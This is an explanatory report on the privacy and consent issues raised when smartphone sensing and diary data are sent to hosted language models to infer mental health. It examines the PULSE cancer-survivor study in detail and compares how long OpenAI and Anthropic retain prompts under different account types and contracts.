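# Privacy and consent when phone sensing and diary data are sent to a hosted language model for health inference

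## What phone sensing and diary data reveal, and who handles them

Phone sensing is the automatic recording of a person's movement, location, screen use and sleep by a phone or wearable. Health studies and apps often pair it with diary entries, short texts or ratings that people give about their current state, sometimes several times a day. Researchers call the diary method ecological momentary assessment, and many of them use "digital phenotyping" to mean reading health from device data in general. Since about 2023, researchers and app makers have been sending both kinds of data to large language models, programs that take in text and answer in text. Many of these models are hosted, meaning they run on the computers of another company, the model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model returns a health inference, an estimate of the person's mental or physical state, based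 on data that may not mention health at all.

### One day's record

Suppose a student, Dana, has joined a study of wellbeing at her university. Dana and her figures are fictional. For comparison, the right-hand column below gives real averages from *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology* (Ringwald, King and colleagues, 2025), a study of phone data collected from 557 adults over 15 days. Just over half of those adults were in mental health treatment at the time, so the averages don't represent a uniformly healthy group.

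| Measure | Dana, a Tuesday in November | Average of the 557 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Time at home | 21.3 hours | 14.8 hours |
| Time walking | 0.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Screen on | 10.6 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Screen unlocks | 131 | 76.5 |
| Outgoing calls | 0 | 2.1 |
| Bedtime | 02:50 | about 22:30 |
| Sleep | 4.7 hours | 7.6 hours |

At 9 p.m., the study's app prompts Dana to describe the day. Dana types, "Told Maya I had a cold and skipped dinner again. Had the laptop open all evening and never started anything."

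The table heavily condenses what the phones recorded. Phones in the Pittsburgh study logged latitude and longitude every 10 to 30 seconds and changes in speed every second, and software then reduced each day to 27 figures. Other teams keep different figures. *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) used 26 features from students at Dartmouth College, including time in dormitories and in fraternity or sorority houses, text messages sent and received, and time in conversation at home or at places to eat. Features like these also describe people who never joined the study, as does Dana's diary entry, which mentions Maya.

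### From record to prompt to inference

A language model takes text, so the study's software writes out Dana's numbers. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system that infers changes in depression and anxiety, gives each measure a readable label followed by fourteen daily values, oldest first. *From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sent the model a table of 28 days by 16 measures, 448 numbers in all, under an opening that gave it the role of a data analyst helping a psychiatrist. The software then adds any other information the researchers want the model to consider, such as the diary text, a personal profile, earlier questionnaire scores or records from past weeks. Together these make up the prompt, which the software sends to the provider through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's model. The sensor part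 of Dana's prompt would include "time at home: 21.3 hours" but no address, and the diary part would contain her entry word for word.

Inferring depression from sensor data relies on patterns that researchers have already published. In the 2025 study by Ringwald and colleagues, people with more severe psychopathology overall walked less, stayed at home more and went to bed later. Ji and colleagues put findings like these in the prompt, for instance that spending more time at home and visiting fewer places may go with higher anxiety. The links are weak, since all 27 sensor measures in the Ringwald study together correlated with each broad kind of psychopathology at only 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. Twenty-one hours at home could equally mean flu or an essay deadline. A guess about Dana is stronger when several measures shift together from their levels in her earlier weeks.

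Diaries reveal more. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* that people often imply a symptom without stating it. Their example, "I keep doing things I'm supposed to enjoy, but nothing lands anymore", describes anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, without naming it. They asked 108 adults to talk for about a minute each day about the day's most significant event, and six commercial models scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychopathology. For differences between people, the scores correlated with participants' self-ratings at 0.42 on average, about as well as ratings by friends, family or clinicians usually do. For changes from day to day, the correlation was 0.28. The scores agreed with clinical interviews on negative mood, detachment and disinhibition, but not on antagonism or anankastia,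 a rigid over-control.

Inference from sensor data alone is less reliable. Englhardt and colleagues' prompts distinguished depressed from non-depressed records with 61.1% accuracy, or 55 of 90 correct where coin tosses would average 45, and the team had excluded borderline cases. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a harder task, judging whether a student's depression score had improved, stayed the same or worsened between two dates at least 50 days apart. Balanced accuracy (the average share of each outcome identified correctly) was 0.57 on 124 pairs of records, against 0.33 for guessing. For anxiety it was 0.43. Such errors do little to protect privacy. If a system marks Dana as "worsened" when she merely had an essay due, a server now holds a false statement about her mental health.

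### Who may hold a copy

By the end of the evening, Dana's Tuesday could be with any of these:

- her phone, which stores the readings and the diary entry at least until it uploads them;
- the server of the study or app, which usually has the fullest version: raw location points, every earlier day, the account or code that ties them together, and later the model's answers;
- the cloud host, the company that rents out the machine on which that server runs, and which may keep backups;
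- the model provider, which receives the prompt, computes the answer and, depending on the contract, stores both for a time;
- the provider's reviewers, staff or contractors who may read a prompt after an automatic check flags it as possible misuse;
- outside tools, such as a service that turns speech into text, a messaging platform, a search engine that the model can call, or analytics code inside the app.

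The outside services that receive the data are the hardest to count. In the trial behind *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026; LMICs are low- and middle-income countries), 20 people wore a sensor for four days and talked with the model over WhatsApp, so their questions and 84 voice messages also passed through Meta's messaging service. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), an analysis of mental health and life-coaching apps, lists advertising networks, AI providers and social media platforms among the possible recipients of user data. Nothing inherently stops an app from sharing a person's information without permission, which would be a serious ethical and legal violation for a licensed therapist.

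Research designs also multiply the copies. The diary study by Ringwald and colleagues averaged the scores of six models, each from a different developer, because the average is steadier than any single model's score. Two of the models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, have open weights that anyone with suitable machines can run, so a company other than the developer may have hosted them. OAK-Mind makes six requests for each prediction: four describe changes in sleep, activity, mobility and phone use, one combines the descriptions, and one estimates how the person would now fill in a questionnaire. The written conclusions from each stage go into the next stage's prompt, so a paragraph about broken sleep and possible depression comes back from the provider and is then sent out again. Ji and colleagues also repeated the test with models from OpenAI, Google and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.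 In their limitations section, they discuss the questionnaires, the student samples and the unchecked narratives, but not the transfer of data to these companies.

A dataset's rules may not settle who handles the data either. Englhardt and colleagues used GLOBEM, a collection of student phone and wearable data whose protection guidelines kept them from publishing raw excerpts. They also could not release the models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the data, because someone might extract excerpts from them. Yet their method put excerpts into prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which ran at OpenAI and Google. The guidelines may well permit this, since sending data to a company under contract is different from publishing it, but the companies still received text that the researchers could not publish.

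### Terms for what happens to a copy

Retention means how long, and in what form, the provider keeps a copy of the prompt and answer after the request. The period varies by provider and contract. Under a contract term called zero data retention, the provider does not store the prompt or answer after responding, apart from listed exceptions.

Per-user isolation is technical separation that keeps one person's data out of the processing and answers for another. *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer survivors, isolated users by starting a fresh copy of its data-access tools for every prediction. A system can isolate users well and still keep their data for years, or delete records within the hour and still mix up two users before then.

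De-identified data are records with names and other direct identifiers removed. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, but someone keeps a key linking the code to the person. For example, Dana becomes P-117, and a file in the study office links P-117 to her email address. Data are anonymous only if nobody, including the study office, can reasonably work out who they are about. Deleting Dana's name does not make her record anonymous, because the location points on the server still end most nights at her address and the diary still mentions Maya. Re-identification means using such details to work out who the person is.

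The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how clinics, insurers and their contractors handle patient records, so many apps fall outside it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost any handling of information about an identifiable person and gives health data extra protection.

### A short history

Researchers began using phone sensing to study mental health about a decade before they combined it with language models. In 2014 StudentLife, a study at Dartmouth, linked students' phone data to their depression, stress and academic performance, and in 2015 Saeb and colleagues linked movement and phone use to depressive symptoms. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then moved from correlations to trained classifiers.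 These classifiers often generalized poorly, and one that worked on one group of students could fall to near chance on another.

In *Data mining for health*, Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues (2018) warned that phone sensing turns everyday actions into health information, and asked who should store or see the raw data, the analytic system and its reports. One proposal at the time was to treat "content-free" data, such as typing rhythm, less strictly than text or speech. They doubted that this distinction would hold, because content-free data can also support inferences about a person.

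Englhardt and colleagues brought language models to this field in 2023, in a paper they describe as the first to use such models on data from several wearable sensors. The models they used are long out of date, but the change in method mattered for privacy. Teams had needed hundreds of labelled records to train a classifier, which they could then run on their own computers. A team using a hosted model needs no training data but has to send its records to the model's host. By 2026 the systems had become more elaborate. OAK-Mind splits the work among specialised prompts, and PULSE lets the model choose which sensor data to request.

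Hosted models are not always more accurate. When Feng and colleagues forecast students' mental health a week ahead, smaller networks trained for the task outperformed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. When Ji and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same depression data in one plain prompt, it scored 0.33, no better than guessing, so the gain came from the structure around the model.

### What the person gets in return

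The most tangible gain is less form-filling. In the diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, a minute of talking provided much of the information collected by an 81-item daily questionnaire. Sensing can also fill the gaps between questionnaires. One study in a 2026 systematic review, *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, reported that departures from a person's usual movements, together with other behaviour, could signal a relapse up to 72 hours ahead. This may give someone with a history of relapse time to call a clinician.

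People also seem to like having their own data explained. In the four-day WhatsApp trial, ratings of how accessible health data felt rose from 2.15 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, though ratings of understanding rose only from 3.05 to 3.60. In *HiMe* (2026), nine people used a self-hosted health assistant for two months and rated it between 4.00 and 4.67 out of 5. Several said its unprompted sleep and recovery reports drew them back to data they had ignored.

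There is less evidence of better health. After eight weeks with MindScape, a journaling app that bases its questions on a student's own phone data, 20 students reported better wellbeing. But when Mehjabin and colleagues checked the phone data, the relevant behaviour had improved in the three days after only 45.8% of entries. They argue, reasonably, that journaling might help over two months without improving behaviour within three days. Samples across the field are also small. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that the median sample was about 60 people and that only 2% of studies tested their models on an outside group.

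Any benefits seem to depend on following one person over time. According to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents with Anhedonia*, GPT ratings and phone data tracked changes within each adolescent but did not explain differences between them. Feng and colleagues likewise found that labeling each record with its user raised their networks' forecasting scores by more than 0.3, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A service can remove Dana's name and still offer her these benefits, but it has to keep her daily records linked under one code.

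## PULSE: a cancer-survivor study that used a hosted model

PULSE keeps a linked record for each participant and sends much of it to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, built the system to estimate, several times a day, whether a cancer survivor wants emotional support and is available to receive it. PULSE uses Claude Sonnet (the team specifies version 4.6 for its control analyses) through Anthropic's command-line tool, which sends text from a researcher's computer to the hosted model. The team tested PULSE on old records from 50 people, covering 4,112 diary prompts, and compared each prediction with what the person had reported at the time. No participant received support as a result of these predictions.

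### The participants and their data

The records come from a five-week study of US adults who had received a cancer diagnosis in the previous five years. The team recruited them through social media advertisements between July 2023 and May 2024 (Daniel, Kinchen and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Time-Variant Predictors of Interest in Completing Brief Digital Mental Health Interventions*). Of the 426 people who consented, 407 stayed in the study. Nine in ten were women, 57% had had breast cancer, and 49% had a past diagnosis of major depression. An app asked them about their mood, pain and other things three times a day, and they could add a brief diary entry about the reasons for their feelings. Their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep in the background. Android phones also recorded which kinds of app people used, and some participants agreed to share counts of their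 typing.

Wang and colleagues describe the 50 participants as a random draw from the 399 people with enough data. But each of the 50 has between 74 and 96 entries, out of roughly 105 prompts, while the average across all 407 participants was about 58. A random draw would be very unlikely to produce that gap. The results probably describe people who kept their diaries unusually steadily. The team compared the 50 with everyone else, but not on response rates.

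### One prediction, step by step

Wang and colleagues publish the trace of one prediction, from a day in December, about a person they call Participant 089. PULSE's opening prompt contained instructions and three kinds of personal data. The first was a profile covering demographics, cancer type, treatment history and scores on psychological questionnaires. The second was the diary entry for that moment, about a close friend's funeral and the participant's worry over a parent's health. The third was what the team calls session memory, a file of notes the model had written about 089 after earlier predictions.

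The model could then request more data through eight tools, small programs that run on the researchers' side, look up the answer in the stored data and return it in words. It requested overviews of that day and the day before, which showed a phone that had not moved and two minutes of screen use by mid-morning. In 089's own history, the usual figure was about 14 minutes an hour. The model then searched other participants' records for "funeral friend", and most of the survivors who had written about grief had wanted support. But the notes showed that over 39 earlier entries, three of them about grief, 089 had both wanted support and been available for it only 6% of the time. The model followed the notes and correctly predicted that 089 did not want support.

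After each prediction, PULSE calls the model once more to add a lesson of a sentence or two to the notes. That call includes a label for whether the person had both wanted support and been available, taken from their own survey answers. Later prompts include all the notes.

Every tool result goes to Anthropic in the next call. The right-hand column shows the share of predictions in which the model used the tool.

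| Tool | What it returns to the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| get_daily_summary | An overview of one or more days across all sensors | 99.7% |
| get_behavioral_timeline | The day in blocks of one to six hours | 99.7% |
| find_peer_cases | Similar cases from other participants, with how those people reported feeling | 99.7% |
| compare_to_baseline | How far a figure lies from this person's norm | 60.7% |
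| find_similar_days | The person's own earlier days that looked alike, with the emotions they reported | 14.2% |
| query_sensing | Hourly or daily figures from one sensor | 4.9% |
| query_raw_events | Single events, such as app sessions, unlocks and bouts of typing | 4.4% |
| get_receptivity_history | Up to 14 days of the person's answers on availability, with mood trends | 4.3% |

Part of PULSE's design limits the data sent to the hosted model. Its tools compute summaries, so the model receives "35.7 km of travel" for one participant and not the route, and Wang and colleagues list no location points among the raw events. The model used the tool for retrieving raw events in fewer than one in twenty predictions, which suggests that a version without it would perform nearly as well, though nobody has tested one.

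The total volume is still large, at about seven million tokens of input per participant, or some five million words (a token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). Each person had 82 predictions, and each prediction took about 88,000 tokens. Much of this is probably repetition, because a hosted model doesn't remember earlier calls. The software normally resends the whole conversation each time, and a prediction took 6.2 calls on average. By the end of the five weeks, the notes on each person averaged 51,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 tokens, so six copies would come to nearly 80,000 tokens. The team also ran five versions of the system on the same 4,112 moments. Three of them read the current diary entry, so each entry went to the provider at least three times, not counting the control analyses.

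The model returned more than the researchers needed. For each moment, it gave 16 yes-or-no judgements, including whether the person was lonely, miserable or in pain, along with three scores, a written rationale and a level of confidence. The analysis concentrates on four of the 16 judgements. The scores also overstated distress, with predicted negative mood averaging about 6.2 when participants' own ratings averaged about 3.2. Any stored copy of the scores would contain that error.

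### What a separate process separates

PULSE starts a fresh copy of its tool server for each prediction, which the paper describes in one sentence as "ensuring per-user data isolation". Each copy runs as a separate process with its own memory. Up to five predictions ran at the same time, and if they had all shared one server, a bug could have answered a question about one participant with another's screen times, or left one person's results in memory where the next query could retrieve them. Separate processes make such mix-ups much less likely.

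A separate process doesn't restrict which files the program can open, though. Wang and colleagues don't say whether each server could read only one participant's file or could read all of them and relied on the software to pick the right one. The second arrangement is common and usually works, but it depends on one line of code passing the correct participant number. The notes also have to be kept after the process ends, because they are used in the next prediction about the same person, so keeping them separate depends on the software loading the right file.

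The team may have been thinking more about the test's validity than about privacy. In machine learning, "leakage" usually means that a model has seen answers it is supposed to predict. To guard against this, PULSE's code blocks any data recorded after the moment of prediction, and its pool of comparison cases excludes the person being assessed. These rules make the accuracy figures more trustworthy but don't affect what Anthropic receives.

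Nor do the separate processes reach beyond the researchers' own computers. The prompts of all 50 participants went to the same company, probably through one account, and any separation between requests after that point was up to Anthropic's systems. (Providers have had leaks of their own, which a later section covers.)

### Other people's cases in the prompt

The find_peer_cases tool deliberately adds other participants' data to the prompt. It searches the records of the 349 eligible people outside the test group and returns the most similar cases, labelled with what those people reported about their mood and their wish for support. Wang and colleagues call this calibration. A model may predict that anyone who writes about a funeral wants comfort, and it can use the cases to check how often people in that position said they did.

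One search method compares a day's sensor figures with other people's days. The other compares diary entries by the words they share, using TF-IDF, a standard technique that gives more weight to words that few entries contain. An entry with an unusual word is therefore more likely to come up when someone else uses the same word, and unusual details are often the ones that could identify a person.

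Other parts of the paper strongly suggest that the returned cases include the diary text itself, although the description of the tool mentions only the outcomes. For Participant 258, who had written about feeling tired and frazzled, the search returned 15 diary cases with similar language, together with their labels. In the single-call version of the system, the prompt includes the most similar entries along with their outcomes. The code, which the team plans to release on publication, would show whether the text is included.

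If the peer cases include diary text, the words of well over 50 people reached Anthropic. The model is instructed to look up peer cases, and it did so in nearly every prediction. If a lookup typically returned 15 cases, the diary-reading version alone sent about 60,000 copies of other people's cases, from a pool of about 16,000 labelled entries. Even if it sent only the labels, the software sent health information about people whose moods it was not predicting.

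The peer cases also break per-user isolation in its usual sense, because the model processes one survivor's data to make predictions about another. This did little direct harm in a replay, since only researchers read the results and the cases carried no names. It would matter more in a live service. The model writes a rationale for each prediction, and its rationale for 089 already refers to what other grieving participants wanted. If an app showed these rationales to users or their clinicians, a phrase from one survivor's diary could appear in a rationale written for another.

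### The price of sending less

Data minimisation means sending only what a task needs, and PULSE is unusual in showing how this affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran the system with and without the current diary entry. They also compared the eight-tool version with a simpler one that put a prepared summary into a single call. The last column of the table gives results for MiniLM, a much smaller model that turns text into numbers for an ordinary statistical classifier. All figures are balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

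| Prediction | One call, sensors | Tools, sensors | One call, sensors and diary | Tools, sensors and diary | MiniLM, sensors and diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | 0.507 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.743 | 0.681 |
| Available for it | 0.542 | 0.713 | 0.552 | 0.722 | 0.603 |
| Positive mood above own norm | 0.502 | 0.595 | 0.530 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Negative mood above own norm | 0.510 | 0.591 | 0.666 | 0.716 | 0.679 |
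| Average | 0.515 | 0.637 | 0.601 | 0.725 | 0.664 |

Out of 100 moments when a person wanted support and 100 when they did not, the tool-using system would classify about 149 correctly with the diary entry and about 130 without it. For predicting whether someone was available, the equivalent figures are 144 with the diary entry and 143 without it. An app that only needed to predict availability could therefore leave the diary text out of the prompt with almost no loss of accuracy, but one that needed to predict mood would lose a good deal, since the scores for both mood predictions fall by 0.125.

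The figures in the table pool all the predictions, so they partly reflect how well the system learned that some people are nearly always available and others rarely are. When each person is scored separately and the scores are averaged, the score for predicting availability falls from 0.722 to 0.603, while the score for predicting whether someone wants support falls only from 0.743 to 0.698. Phone data seem fairly good for identifying people who are usually free, but much weaker for identifying when a particular person is free. A single question at enrolment might provide some of the information about who is usually free, without any sensing.

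The "sensors" versions are also less private than the label suggests. They leave out only today's diary entry, and the model still receives information about how people answered past surveys through the notes, the peer cases and the person's own earlier days. The comparison therefore measures the effect of withholding one entry from a system that already has weeks of them, not how well PULSE would work for someone who had never kept a diary.

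Keeping a long history improved predictions surprisingly little. When the team removed the running notes, accuracy in predicting whether someone wanted support fell by about 0.025, and the other predictions showed no consistent change. Averaged over all four predictions, the first ten entries scored only 0.029 below those after the fortieth, even though the system had far less information about the person at that stage. Phone data also accumulate over the weeks, so the notes can't account for all of that small gain. A service that deleted its notes every week or two might lose little accuracy, though according to the model's own explanation, the notes were the deciding evidence for 089.

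The tools made a much larger difference. With the diary included, they raised the average from 0.601 to 0.725. One possible explanation is that the model with tools got more attempts, so the team let the single-call version answer up to seven times and take a majority vote. The gap shrank only slightly, from 0.131 with one answer to 0.126 with seven. But the two versions still didn't have access to the same information. The tool-using model could look further back in a person's history and examine any sensor's data in more detail, so part of its advantage may come from seeing more data. This matters for privacy because the model could get by with less data if its advantage came from choosing data well, but not if it came from seeing more.

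Wang and colleagues did not test PULSE without the peer cases, its most intrusive feature, so nobody knows whether the data from 349 other people improved the predictions.

Of the options in the study, MiniLM comes closest to keeping all data in-house, because it is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop without sending diary text or sensor data to a model provider. It averaged 0.664, which is 0.061 below the full system and slightly above the tool-using version without the current diary. Training it took about 16,000 labelled entries from the other 349 participants, far more than many studies have. The results also suggest a mixed design, in which MiniLM would read the diaries locally for the three emotional predictions and the hosted model would judge availability from sensor data. Taking the best figure from each would give an average of about 0.69, compared with 0.725 for sending everything.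 Nobody has built this design, and it would still send sensor data to the provider.

### Consent, account and storage

Daniel and colleagues report that a trained coordinator explained the procedures to participants by phone and obtained their informed consent, and that the university's review board for health research approved the study. Wang and colleagues add that participants consented to phone sensing and to the surveys, and say they had the board's approval to use the data. Daniel and Philip Chow, who led earlier analyses of these participants, are also co-authors of PULSE, so the records did not pass through an unrelated research group before reaching Anthropic, the outside party.

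None of these accounts mentions whether the coordinator told participants about a language model or a company that would run one. It would have been hard to give specifics, because the last participants enrolled in May 2024, well before Anthropic released the model that the control analyses used. The team's publications don't show whether the consent form had general wording about outside services or future research that covers the transfer, or whether the review board considered it.

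Wang and colleagues write that using a hosted model for behavioural health data raises questions about transmission and storage, and that a model on the person's own device would avoid sending data out. Their main safeguard is de-identification, replacing participant IDs with numeric study codes. In this report's terms, the data are pseudonymised if anyone still holds the key linking codes to participants, and the team must have had one at some stage. Chow, Slipetz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying person-level factors to guide digital mental health treatments for cancer survivors*, mention background checks on applicants to guard against fraudulent responses. The study also paid participants up to $100 each.

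Wang and colleagues don't mention screening diary entries for names or places before sending them. The profile can be distinctive too. Six of the 50 were the only person in the test group with their type of cancer, and all of them had recently been diagnosed, which narrows the possibilities further. The published trace for 089 includes the diary entry word for word. One version of the paper gives the exact day, while a later one sensibly gives only the month. A later section covers how easily someone could trace such a record.

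The team also doesn't report which type of account it used or how long Anthropic kept the prompts. Personal subscriptions and commercial accounts can both run the command-line tool, but Anthropic's storage terms differ between them, so naming the account type would have let readers look up the storage period. Without either detail, readers can't tell whether Anthropic stored 50 people's diaries for days, for years, or not at all.

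### What other sensing papers disclose

Two other recent papers reuse student data. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on the College Experience dataset, which Dartmouth collected from 215 students between 2017 and 2022 and released in October 2024. Ji and colleagues used part of the same dataset, along with GLOBEM, so at least two teams have sent records from the Dartmouth study to OpenAI's models. Their implementation notes list the model, its temperature (a setting for how varied the answers are) and five runs per method, but not the account or its storage terms.

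*LENS* (2025) links sensor signals from a Garmin watch and an Android app to written descriptions of mental health. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an app called PRIVA-SEE showed people what a language model could infer from their own phones and asked whether they would reconsider the access they give apps.

| Paper | People | Permission or notice | Where the data go |
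|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cancer survivors, recruited 2023–24 | Review board approval; informed consent to sensing and surveys | Anthropic, under study codes; no account type or storage period |
| Feng and colleagues | 215 Dartmouth students, 2017–22 | Public dataset | GPT-4.1, plus three sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 |
| Ji and colleagues | Students in two datasets | Public datasets | GPT-5.4 for both; models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and GPT-5.2, for GLOBEM |
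| *LENS* | People reporting depression and anxiety symptoms three times a day | Signed certification for researchers who want the data | A US government research archive, in non-identifiable form |
| *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* | US adults recruited online, paid $15 | Review board approval; privacy policies and a study overview at sign-up | A language model, whose inferences the participants then saw |

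Leaving out whether the provider stores prompts is easier to defend when the dataset is public. If any researcher can obtain the records, a provider that keeps a copy learns little it couldn't have learned elsewhere, although students who enrolled in 2017 could hardly have expected a language model to read their sleep and movement data. But Daniel and colleagues share the cancer survivors' data only on reasonable request, so a stored prompt might be the only copy outside the research team's control.

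The archive that holds the *LENS* data sets stricter rules for researchers than most papers describe for model providers. To get the data, a researcher needs a sponsoring institution and the signature of one of its authorised officials. Of the five groups of participants, PRIVA-SEE's got the most direct explanation, with links to readable policies before they took part. PRIVA-SEE was a privacy study, and its participants' role was to react to what a model could work out about them.

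## How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep what they are sent

How long Anthropic keeps a prompt depends mainly on the type of account, which Wang and colleagues did not report for PULSE. It also depends on the model, the API feature that carries the text, and whether an automatic check flags it. Much the same is true of OpenAI. As of early December 2026, a provider could keep no copy of a diary entry, or could keep one for 30 days, for two years, or until someone deletes the file.

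### OpenAI's logs and stored state

To catch misuse of its API, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, answers and the results of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers that "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. It also stores "application state", the data an API feature needs to keep working, such as a conversation that the next request will continue. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

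The logs cover nearly every feature, but the stored state depends on the endpoint, the API address that receives one kind of request. OpenAI's older chat endpoint stores no state for ordinary text. The newer one, Responses, stores each answer for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and turning it off does not remove the log copy. Uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them. For some features for building assistants, OpenAI keeps items indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and then takes another 30 days to remove them.

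OpenAI does not log or store anything sent to its transcription endpoint, so a voice diary like those Ringwald and colleagues collected would leave no copy there. The transcript would then normally go into a prompt, where the usual 30-day retention applies.

One of OpenAI's stricter arrangements excludes what customers send from human review, which implies that the company's staff can read ordinary logs when they have a reason to.

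### Anthropic's default: no storage, or 30 days

Anthropic has published two statements about its default retention of API data that seem to conflict. Its developer page, *API and data retention*, states that conversation content "is not retained by default", except with Anthropic's strongest models. Its policy page for business customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, states that Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. A researcher who had read only the developer page might tell an ethics board that Anthropic stores nothing.

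The 30-day rule is almost certainly the one in force. On the developer page, Anthropic refers readers to the business policy for its standard periods. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how administrators turn storage on for part of an account by choosing "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", a setting that organisations with 30-day storage don't see. Customers also negotiate zero data retention with a sales team, which they would have little reason to do if everyone already had it. When Anthropic imposed 30-day storage on users of its strongest models in June 2026, it told customers without a zero-retention arrangement that nothing would change for them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

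Anthropic has not explained the other sentence. It appears in a list of commitments about what individual features store, so it may mean only that an ordinary request, unlike a file upload, creates no lasting object. Either way, a study team should write "up to 30 days" in its documents.

Anthropic keeps some data for longer. If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years, so if a researcher clicks thumbs-down on a poor mood estimate, Anthropic may keep the diary entry behind that estimate for longer. Where the contract permits, it may also anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep the anonymised data for longer.

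### What zero data retention leaves out

Both companies require approval for zero data retention. OpenAI also offers approved customers a less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the abuse monitoring logs but still lets features store state. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Europe need approval for one of these controls or a related one. Anthropic approves zero retention separately for each organisation, so a university department that opens a new account can't assume that another department's arrangement covers it.

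Some data is still stored under a zero data retention agreement. Batch jobs and uploaded files leave stored copies at both companies, because those features can't work without storage. Anthropic can still keep flagged text for up to two years, and it retains its safety classifiers' results under every such agreement. Both companies can keep whatever the law requires them to keep. If OpenAI's scanner flags an image as possible child abuse material, the company holds it for manual review, whatever the contract. Outside services that the model calls, such as websites it fetches, follow their own rules.

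Zero retention does not cover a real diary entry that a researcher pastes into Anthropic's Console, the web page where developers try out prompts, even if it covers every prompt the study's software sends. Anthropic also warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that zero retention does not cover. For example, software that switches from ordinary requests to batch jobs, which are not covered, will usually keep working without an error message.

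### Four thousand diary prompts by four routes

Suppose a team sends 4,000 old diary entries, about as many as there are test moments in PULSE, to a hosted model on 1 December 2026. Anthropic's special rule for its strongest systems doesn't cover this model, and no classifier flags anything.

| Route | OpenAI's copy lasts | Anthropic's copy lasts | With zero data retention | Covered by a health-data contract |
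|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API request | Up to 30 days, to 31 December (at least 30 if Responses stores the answers) | Up to 30 days, to 31 December | No stored copy | Yes, at both |
| Batch job | Until the team deletes it | 29 days, to 30 December | Same as without it | Not at Anthropic; probably not at OpenAI |
| Uploaded files | Until the team deletes them or they expire | Until the team deletes them or they expire | Same as without it | Not at Anthropic; probably not at OpenAI |
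| Consumer account | Until the user deletes the chats, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chats, then up to 30 days; longer if the user allows training | Not available | No |

A batch job is a long list of requests that the provider processes on its own schedule, usually at a lower price. It suits a study of old records, where nobody is waiting for an answer. Using a batch job barely changes how long Anthropic keeps the data, but it means OpenAI keeps a copy with no set end date, whereas its copy of an ordinary request has one.

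When a prompt draws on an uploaded file, the text also passes through an ordinary request, so deleting the file doesn't remove any copy in the logs. Both companies allow an expiry date to be set at upload, which at least means that the file will be deleted even if the student who uploaded it has left.

Consumer accounts are the hardest to clear because a person has to delete the chats, and all of a project's chats may be in one research assistant's personal history. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*, which also covers the command-line tool when someone uses it through a personal plan. For people who allow training on their chats, Anthropic set a retention period of five years when it introduced that choice in August 2025.

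Data sent through Claude Code, the command-line tool that PULSE used, can also be kept for longer on business plans. Organisations can use the Compliance API to audit their members' use, and when it captures Claude Code sessions from people's own machines, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default. Sessions under zero data retention are exempt. A university that bought the feature to oversee its staff could end up keeping survivors' diary entries for longer than any other route in the table normally allows.

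If Anthropic flagged one prompt on 1 December 2026, it could keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033, while the other 3,999 prompts would be deleted by New Year.

### Routes that a health-data contract covers

US law requires a company that handles patient records for a clinic or insurer to sign a business associate agreement. This contract mainly governs how the company protects the records and need not shorten the time it keeps them. Anthropic presents its version as an alternative to zero data retention. Under it, Anthropic may still store prompts, but with encryption, access controls and a log of who viewed them. Eligible organisations can accept the standard contract online, and it takes effect within about an hour.

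The health contract covers ordinary requests, including documents sent inside the prompt. It doesn't cover batch jobs, uploaded files, the Console, consumer plans, Claude Code or most test features. A team that uses a business API key can run Claude Code under zero data retention, but the health contract still doesn't cover it. A clinic that wanted to run PULSE on its patients under this contract would have to replace Claude Code with direct calls to the API.

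Mistakes are harder to make here than under zero retention, because the API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature. One risk remains in structured outputs, where the developer supplies a form for the model to fill in. Anthropic stores the blank form separately for up to 24 hours without the protections that apply to the prompt, and tells customers to keep patient details out of it.

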